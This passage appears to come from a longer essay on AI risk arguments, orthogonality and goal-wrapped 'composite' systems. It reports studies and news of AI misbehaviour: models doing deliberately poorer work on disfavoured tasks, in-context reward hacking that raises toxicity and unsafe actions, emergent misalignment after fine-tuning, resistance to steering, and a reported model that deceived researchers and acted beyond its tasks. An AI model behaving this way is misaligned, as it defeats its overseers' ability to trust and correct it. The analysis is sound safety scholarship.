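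If models have stable preferences, a wrapper's goal may have to compete with them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers then looked for a set of utilities that would explain each model's choices. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variability σ, and the probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is

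$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variabilities are 1, the model picks *x* about 76% of the time.

Utilities of this kind explained the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, like the one between tea, coffee and cocoa. A model that chose at random between each pair would have circular preferences in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models had them in less than 1%. This supports Taylor's claim that consistent preferences tend to go with intelligence. The largest models also chose the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time when they answered open-ended questions.

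Different models' utilities also became more alike as the models grew. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this happened because the models had learned from overlapping text. That would weaken it as evidence for the convergence claim, that every superintelligence people build would end up with one of a small set of goals. The shared preferences also don't look like moral insight. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o valued one life in Japan as much as about ten in the United States, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

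Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their preferences had changed. This fits the argument that an agent with a goal has a reason to keep it. However, it is only a pattern in the models' answers, and Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that models actively resist changes. When they trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, including in situations the training had not covered. Developers can therefore change these preferences through training.

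Critics doubt that the method measures values at all. Models often pick option A whichever outcome it describes, so their answers depend partly on position. Mazeika and colleagues ask each question in both orders and treat a model that always picks A as indifferent, which is reasonable but means that many of the preferences are weak. Answers also depend on the wording of the question, which originally asks which state of the world the model would prefer, given a piece of news about it. When a critic instead asked what the model would do, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. The exchange rates between lives also move much closer to one when models reason before answering. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found similar instability in cultural preferences, which changed with trivial details such as the number of points on the rating scale.

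A better test is whether the preferences affect anything else the model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first measured the preferences of seven models and found them very consistent. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing what the prize was. The researchers also changed the prompt in other ways to check that the quality of the work could vary.

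| Version expected to differ | Compared with | How often it won |
|---|---|---|
| Prize the model ranks high | Prize the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Explicit call for effort | No such call | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Prize that funds something harmful | No prize | 40.5% |

Offering the models a prize they preferred made no detectable difference to how well they wrote, although they clearly wrote better when the prompt asked for effort. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's consistent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate it. This evidence suggests that if someone wraps such a model in an objective, its ranking of countries or religions is unlikely to interfere with that objective.

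The harmful prizes, which were causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, did affect the work. Even after the researchers removed outright refusals, work for these prizes lost to work for no prize in about 60% of the decided comparisons, though the models plainly had the skill to do better. Training can therefore make a model serve a goal badly as well as refuse it, and someone who looked only at refusals would miss the poorer work.

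Other research suggests that how preferences relate to behaviour depends on how each is measured. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models' persistence at a task that earned money for a donation depended on who would receive it, so persistence may be more sensitive to preferences than the quality of a single piece of writing is. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models gave less weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when playing strategic games than when answering questions designed to reveal their preferences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from choices with uncertain outcomes described models' later actions considerably better than stated preferences did. Builders are therefore likely to learn more about what a model will do with a goal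 from its decisions than from its stated preferences.

### Models that return to the question

Instead of writing a new goal in the prompt, a builder could try to change a model's behaviour with activation steering, which adds a pattern to the model's internal activity while it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that a model sometimes recovers while the steering is still active. They asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability and steered it towards the subject of body positions. The model began writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability.

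Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 trials, and four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. No restarts occurred in 7,892 trials without steering, so the restarts were a response to it. When the prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and correct itself if it went off topic, the rate rose to 14.8%. When the researchers switched off 26 internal features associated with self-correction, it fell to 2.8%.

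In these experiments the model returned to the user's question, so it was serving the goal in the prompt rather than a hidden goal of its own. Detecting the problem also seems to depend mostly on the text already written. When researchers start an unsteered model's answer with off-topic text, it corrects itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for a steered model. The steering involved irrelevant subjects, so the results don't show whether a model would resist a change to its goals. McKenzie and colleagues warn that the same tendency could protect a model from malicious steering or interfere with steering meant to make it safer, because the model can't distinguish between the two.

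### Narrow training with broad effects

A builder can also change a model's dispositions by training it further, but this may also change behavior the builder did not target. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of such questions, while the original model never did. The effect largely vanished when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a class on computer security. The model had apparently learned to write bad code and also learned something about the kind of assistant that would do so secretly.

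Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, offer a partial explanation of why training a model on code led to hostile answers about other subjects. To find the vector for a trait such as malice or flattery, they prompted a model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and took the average difference in its internal activity between the two cases. Adding this vector to the model's activity strengthened the trait. When further training gave a model one of these traits, its internal activity tended to shift along the same vector. A single internal change can therefore affect behaviour in many situations.

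Both results count against the idea that a trained model keeps its dispositions separate, because changing one behaviour altered others that the trainers had not targeted. This resembles the problem with the reversed-score chess engine, where changing one component of the goal left others that no longer fitted. Persona vectors come closer to controlling character separately, but strong steering can also reduce a model's general ability.

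Neither result is evidence against weak orthogonality. Emergent misalignment arguably supports it a little, since a modest amount of training made a capable model hostile without making it incapable. The results mainly show a difficulty for someone who wants to give a model one particular goal and nothing else, because training can easily install a disposition but may install several others too.

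### When the wrapper does the optimising

Even without further training, a wrapper can make a language model behave in ways that neither the wrapper's builder nor the model's developer intended. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, calls one such effect in-context reward hacking. The model acts, its action changes the world, and it receives the result as part of its next prompt. Repeating this process can improve performance on the stated objective while making harmful side effects worse.

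Suppose a company asks a model to write posts that will get more replies. The model writes a post, sees how many replies it got, and writes a new version to get more. When Pan simulated this with GPT-4, the posts became more engaging and more toxic with each round. Pan had not asked for toxicity, and it still increased when the prompt included an explicit instruction to avoid it. Competition between four GPT-4 agents also increased engagement and toxicity.

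Pan calls this output refinement, because the loop improves the text itself. In policy refinement, the loop changes how the agent does its task. In simulated tasks such as making payments, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received error messages when an action failed. They often found another way to finish the task, but took more unsafe actions as they tried to get past more errors.

The loop partly serves the same function as the search in a composite system. Each round of proposals builds on the scores from the last, as with the robot planner in V-JEPA 2, but here the scores come from the world. The objective and the repetition create pressure towards engagement, which can outweigh the model's trained tendency to be polite.

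In the posting task, the larger Claude 3 models became more toxic than the smaller ones, so greater ability did not remove the problem. All of the models Pan tested for this effect are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. However, the mechanism does not depend on a particular model, and a test that stops after one post would miss it. Pan therefore recommends testing with more rounds of feedback and more kinds of feedback loop, so that the evaluation covers the system that will act as well as the model inside it.

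## Deployed agents and what the risk argument needs

No experiment on changed objectives has involved a system that could cause a catastrophe. Whether the wrapper construction matters to that danger depends on what the argument for catastrophic risk assumes. Müller and Cannon give the argument two premises, but one of them combines several claims. Splitting them up gives four premises:

1. People can build systems that are very good at changing the world to fit an objective.
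2. A system's capability does not guarantee that its objective is acceptable.
3. Many objectives make harmful means useful.
4. Someone will build and run a very capable system with an objective of this kind.

A composite system is enough for the first premise, because that premise concerns what the whole system can bring about. It is enough for the second if a builder can write a bad objective into the wrapper and the predictor's output will still help achieve it. It is enough for the third if the search covers harmful options and the predictor can correctly predict that they would work. The fourth premise is mostly about people. The relocation objection, that the goal is in the wrong part of the system, makes no difference here, because a composite system that floods a valley does the same damage whichever part has the goal.

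A unified mind with its own goal matters in another version of the risk argument, where training produces a goal that nobody chose and the system hides it. A composite system with a goal-neutral predictor can't fail this way, so evidence for that version has to come from trained models.

Weak orthogonality says that almost any goal can go with high intelligence. The four premises require this only for a few bad objectives that people might really use. But unlike weak orthogonality, they also require that people be able to build these combinations, which an existence proof can't show.

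### A web browser and a few lines of code

The online essay *Steering systems* describes a composite system meant to show how little the argument needs. It has four ingredients:

- a set of actions, which at the start is everything a program can do with a web browser;
- a world modeller, which predicts the next state of the world and the actions that will then be available;
- an evaluator, which gives each state a score;
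- a pruner, which picks the few actions worth exploring.

About a dozen lines of code join them. The program stops if the current state scores above a target. Otherwise it gets promising actions from the pruner, uses the world modeller to predict where each one leads, and repeats from there. An optional line carries out each action as the search explores it, which keeps the forecasts from drifting too far from reality. This makes the search itself risky, because a branch that the program later abandons may already have sent emails or spent money.

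The pruner performs most of the system's work, as one would expect given how much computation it takes to search through plans. But it doesn't need a goal of its own, just as a person can list ten ways to reach someone else's target without adopting that target. According to the essay, each part could be safe and easy to understand when used alone, yet the whole could become dangerous if someone installed a better world modeller, installed a better pruner, gave the system more time or resources, or gave it a bad evaluator by accident or to see what happens. The first three changes make the system more capable of pursuing the same objective, while the fourth changes only the objective.

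The essay also argues that the dangerous step takes little work. Hundreds of engineers trained GPT-4, but one developer can write a script that turns its answers into actions. This supports the fourth premise because it suggests that many people could complete such a system once the parts exist.

Joining the parts may be harder than that, however, because the search may settle on plans that the predictor misjudges, as it did in Tirinzoni and colleagues' tests with a learned predictor. *Steering systems* assumes parts that work at least as well as a human would, and says that the sketch isn't necessarily a good design.

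The essay's author identifies a more basic disagreement about how capable a system must be before it is dangerous. The author thinks the physical world is easy to rearrange and the worst strategies, such as inventing new biotechnology or deceiving people on a large scale, require only slightly superhuman ability. Others think these strategies require far more ability, which would give people much more time to notice problems in weaker systems.

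### When harmful means score well

Suppose a composite system runs a shop's advertising, and its objective counts sales. Its predictor predicts 1,200 sales from honest adverts and 1,500 from fake reviews, so the system posts fake reviews. The owner notices and changes the objective to subtract 400 points if the system posts fake reviews. That option now scores 1,100, so the system would choose honest adverts over posting the reviews itself. But it can also hire an agency to post them, which scores 1,450 because the penalty doesn't apply, so it hires the agency.

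This system causes harm because its list of options includes a harmful one and its score doesn't count the harm. No part of it is malicious or wants to deceive the owner. For ordinary harms, then, the third premise doesn't require a unified mind.

The argument from fake reviews to catastrophe also needs instrumental convergence, the claim that money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any final goal, so very different systems would compete with people for them. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* reports that the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined Bostrom's version of this claim in 2024 and found gaps in the step from useful means to harmful ones. Gallow accepts that the claim contains "grains of truth" but thinks that calling existential catastrophe the default outcome greatly overstates it.

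If Gallow is right, the third premise should read "some objectives" instead of "many", and the estimated risk should fall. The argument would still work for any objective that favoured harmful means, so people's choice of objectives would matter more.

### Could the system just give advice?

One way to avoid the fourth premise is to leave out the link to action. Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this as "tool AI". A tool and an agent both calculate which action would do best by some measure, but the tool shows the user the result, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. He thought programmers could separate calculation from action in most software, and advanced AI would probably work the same way.

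In the construction's terms, Karnofsky's tool is a composite system in which a person replaces the link to action. If programmers can easily separate the two steps, which is what makes tool AI possible, they can also easily rejoin them and turn the tool into an agent.

Yudkowsky answered in 2012 with *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, which argues that even the tool's advice could be dangerous. He lists four abilities the proposed tool would need that nobody had explained how to build: working out what the user wants, predicting what actions will do, finding good plans without checking them all, and explaining its choice.

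Yudkowsky illustrates the planning problem with the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can work out exactly what a given series of turns does, yet researchers took about 30 years to develop a program that could solve every position in at most 20 moves. A tool that solves harder problems would need to invent new methods, and its advice would depend on details of those methods as well as on the user's wishes.

Explanations cause a different problem. If a chess computer's reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions, nobody can check it. The designer could require the tool to give plans that users understand, and score it by how accurate the users' beliefs are. But Yudkowsky repeats an example from a reader in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and dies, so the forecast was accurate,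 the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing.

This is a good reply to the view that advice is automatically safe. It doesn't show that a tool is as dangerous as an agent, because a person can still refuse the advice. Yudkowsky says he isn't claiming that any particular failure is certain, and he leaves open whether a planning tool might be the best design. Scientist AI is a later attempt to remove some of these problems by training the predictor not to favour any effect of its answers.

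### Why users might remove the human

Even if tools are safer, people may not keep using them. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will favour systems that act without waiting for approval. Suppose an AI takes a minute to plan each purchase and an employee takes a minute to approve it. However fast the AI becomes, each purchase will still take at least the employee's minute, so the process can never run more than twice as fast.

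Human judgement may also stop improving the results. Gwern describes chess tournaments in which each team combined people and computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams were increasingly winning because a human on the other team had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking the wrong square.

The economic argument gives reason to expect pressure towards agents, but it doesn't show how widely they will be adopted. Gwern grants that laws and the fear of rare disasters could slow adoption. The pressure also varies by task. If an AI spends a week designing a drug trial and a doctor spends an hour checking the design, removing the doctor saves less than 1% of the time.

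Yudkowsky adds that much software already acts without a person approving each action. Cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. A composite system needs only the same permission to act, so the economic argument supports the fourth premise without assuming that any system has a mind of its own.

Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how much computation to spend on a question. He offers a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, since it can choose not to act when acting doesn't help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop.

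If Gwern is right about this, the fourth premise becomes more likely, but the wrapper construction becomes a worse model of the systems people will build. The most capable systems would learn by acting, and their goals would be harder to separate from what they know. Support for the second premise would then have to come mainly from studies of what training produces.

### One kind of intelligence or two?

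Müller and Cannon object that the risk argument uses "intelligence" in two different senses. They accept both that superintelligent AI could escape human control and that the orthogonality thesis is true. But they think a system that escapes control needs general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end.

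They argue that neither sense of intelligence supports both claims. A system with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do, so it might not keep a goal like making paperclips. A system with only instrumental intelligence would be like a chess program, which plays superbly but can't consider anything beyond the board.

Müller and Cannon imagine a Go program called AlphaGo+++. People who fear such a system assume it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, but would never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to allow the first realisation and rule out the second. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, and general intelligence to an army's general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

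But the general is a weak example, because winning the war remains the goal throughout. Häggström (2021) makes a similar reply in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, so he treats all intelligence as instrumental and says that instrumental intelligence is enough for both claims.

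He also separates being able to consider a statement from coming to accept it. A superintelligent Go player could consider any thought that a person can, but greater intelligence makes a system less likely to accept false statements, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", it is false that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal. If "bad" means "causes more suffering than pleasure", the Go player can accept that killing everyone is bad without changing what it does, because it isn't trying to reduce suffering.

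The line looks less arbitrary in a composite system. Being switched off affects the system's score because it changes how many games the system will win. The importance of other things doesn't change that number, even if the predictor knows everything people have said about it. AlphaGo doesn't consider actions outside the game because its options are all moves and it predicts only games. If a builder added emails and bank transfers to the options and extended the predictions to the people who receive them, the system could consider bribery, but it would still have no process for revising its objective.

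Müller and Cannon could answer that only a general mind would think of bribery, and that such a mind would also reflect on its goals. That is a claim about how people must build the proposer, the part that suggests options. Their evidence is that humans reflect on their goals, but humans are only one kind of mind.

Häggström admits that he assumes, without proving it, that a superintelligence can have a stable goal like making paperclips. This would be false if what he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order were true. The Tall Order combines three claims: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them must act on them. All three are controversial, and he doubts that they all hold.

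Even the Tall Order wouldn't guarantee safety. Häggström cites Bostrom's discussion of a world where the true morality is to maximize pleasure. A superintelligence might then convert all available matter, including people, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently.

He also notes that the argument's conclusion is about risk, so it can hold even if there is some doubt about its premises. If the Tall Order has probability *t*, and the chance of catastrophe without it is *r*, the overall chance is at least (1 − *t*)*r*. Someone who gives the Tall Order a probability of 40% and puts the risk without it at 10% should put the overall risk at 6% or more.

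The practical disagreement is smaller than it appears. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do great and perhaps catastrophic damage if people designed or used it badly. They deny only that such AI would be general superintelligence or the result of a singularity. A composite system with a bad objective fits their description of the danger well.

### Possible does not mean likely

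Even if all of this is true, the risk could still be small. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that showing that a dangerous system is possible gives almost no information about how likely one is. It gives several reasons, besides developers' desire for safe systems, why the most capable systems might turn out to be friendly. Developers might mostly build services with limited tasks instead of general agents. An AI might be unable to model social behaviour without acquiring a real sense of social responsibility. If so, the predictor would not be goal-neutral, and it might mislead a harmful wrapper or refuse to serve it. If friendly systems came first, they could probably stop later hostile ones.

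These are reasons for a lower estimate, but a strong correlation between intelligence and good goals doesn't by itself refute the fourth premise, which holds if there is even one exception. Suppose each group that can run a very capable system has an independent 0.1% chance per year of giving it a dangerous objective. The chance that at least one group does so in a given year is 0.5% with five groups and 63% with 1,000, even though 99.9% of systems are fine.

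The calculation leaves out what the other 999 systems do. If their owners use them for defence and they are about as capable as the dangerous system, that system might do only limited damage. Whether it could cause a catastrophe depends on how much easier attack is than defence, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't address.

### Goals that people can read

If a system keeps its goal in a separate part, people can inspect and change the goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that this makes AI much safer. They describe a language agent as a language model plus files that hold its beliefs, desires and plans as ordinary sentences. In one experiment, anyone could read the backstory and daily plans of a character who spent the day campaigning in a local election.

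Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that written goals avoid two common failures of training. Researchers tried to teach a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the red brick over. Developers can instead give a language agent the written goal "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos". Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, also learned to collect keys for their own sake. They expect a language agent to collect only as many keys as it needs.

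The estimate of the effect on risk starts from figures by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who broke the argument into claims and gave each a probability. Each probability assumes that people build artificial general intelligence and that the earlier claims are true.

| Claim | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than equally capable unsafe ones | 40% | 4% | 20% |
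| Some systems meet situations that make them seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The large reduction divides the first and third probabilities by ten and the second by two, which makes the total 200 times smaller. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini chose these factors to illustrate their argument and did not measure them. The total is 0.05% or 1.9% depending on which factors are chosen.

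In experiments by Arghal, Menon and their colleagues, some models collected useless keys or kept pursuing a goal that was no longer in the prompt. These results are reasons to prefer the smaller reduction. We therefore learn from the file what someone told the agent to do, which may differ from what it will do.

People may also understand every word of a goal without foreseeing its results. The shop owner's penalty for fake reviews and Pan's instruction to avoid toxicity were both easy to understand, but neither prevented the harm.

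The language model might also have goals of its own and write plans that secretly serve them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the model doesn't know its answers control an agent, and that it could pursue a long plan only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could find them. The first point no longer holds for many agents, because their prompts include the purpose of their actions. The second is stronger, but it depends on someone reading the notes and recognising what they mean. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest having an older, weaker model check each plan for danger.

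A commenter on the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* asked whether such safeguards would be too slow to compete, and whether attackers could exploit the underlying model. If users abandon readable agents for faster ones, they lose the safety benefit.

### A bad objective instead of a bad mind

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini limit their estimate to cases in which people lose control of an AI, leaving out those in which people deliberately use one to cause a catastrophe. A goal that anyone can edit helps with loss of control but may worsen deliberate misuse, because an attacker can edit it too.

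The philosopher Inchul Yum concludes that making AI easier to align would probably do more harm than good. Kirk-Giannini replies in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* that Yum should instead ask how much alignment changes each outcome compared with carrying on without it. Better surveillance software, for example, will probably arrive whether or not anyone solves alignment, so it shouldn't count against alignment research. Yum's list of harms also leaves out the loss of control that alignment is meant to prevent.

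Suppose readable goals cut the chance of losing control from 10% to 2% and raise the chance of catastrophic misuse from 3% to 6%. The total risk falls from about 13% to about 8%, so the change is worthwhile. If misuse rose to 15% instead, the total would be about 17%, and Yum would be right. Kirk-Giannini argues that Yum hasn't shown that the risk of misuse would rise by more than the risk of losing control would fall. He doesn't claim to have settled these numbers, and nobody has good estimates of them.

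The two dangers also require different safeguards. Developers can test a model before release for bad goals produced by training, but those tests may find nothing wrong when the danger is a bad objective written by a user, because that objective doesn't exist yet. Developers then have to watch how people use the system, check its plans, or restrict who can change its objective. As *Steering systems* points out, a system that makes it easy to specify a good objective probably makes it easy to specify a bad one.

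If training reliably makes a model refuse harmful objectives, a malicious user can't treat it as a neutral component. But someone with full access to the model could try to train the refusals away, and a perfectly goal-neutral predictor would have none to begin with.

### Propaganda with help from ChatGPT

In October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts belonging to two covert influence campaigns. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They hired local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

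The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished under the journalists' names. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles, write pitches to editors and produce batches of social media comments. The comments attracted little attention. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* had described two more groups of accounts, probably based in China, one of which produced comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices.

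In these campaigns, people acted as the wrapper by choosing the objective, deciding what to try and publishing the results, while ChatGPT supplied text. This supports a modest form of the second premise, since a capable model helped with aims its developer opposed. It also shows a limit of Karnofsky's proposal, because keeping a person between the advice and the action offers no protection when that person intends harm.

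The reports are weak evidence for any stronger claim. A request to improve an article may look innocent, so the model's help doesn't show that it would knowingly serve a propagandist. OpenAI can describe only the accounts it found, and outsiders can't tell how many it missed or how often the model refused. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Russian accounts seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. Some claims of success come from the operators' own reports, which they had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

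We also don't know how well the campaigns would have done without AI. OpenAI remarked that they closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier. A system that does this is very different from one that plans and carries out a catastrophe.

### The model OpenAI did not release

The other case from 2026 concerns a model's own behaviour. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had fallen short of the company's safety standard, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks. People had expected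 it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

This supports the second premise in a different way from the wrapper construction, because nobody wrote "deceive the researchers" into an objective. If the report is accurate, training produced a highly capable model with dispositions its developer didn't want, as the learned-goals version of the argument predicts. It is also evidence against the hope that more capable models will automatically behave better.

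The reported deception doesn't show that the model had a final goal. A model might deceive researchers to protect some lasting aim, or only because it had learned that claiming to have finished a task earns approval. We can't tell which from the news reports, because they don't include how often the behaviour occurred or what the tests involved. Evidence from a single model also can't show whether such behaviour becomes more common as capability increases.

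The decision not to release the model is mild evidence against the independence claim, because developers who reject badly behaved models make the ones they release safer on average. This selection works only on faults that the tests detect, and only at companies willing to delay a product. It also happens after the developer has built and tested the model, and a sufficiently capable system might do harm without a public release.
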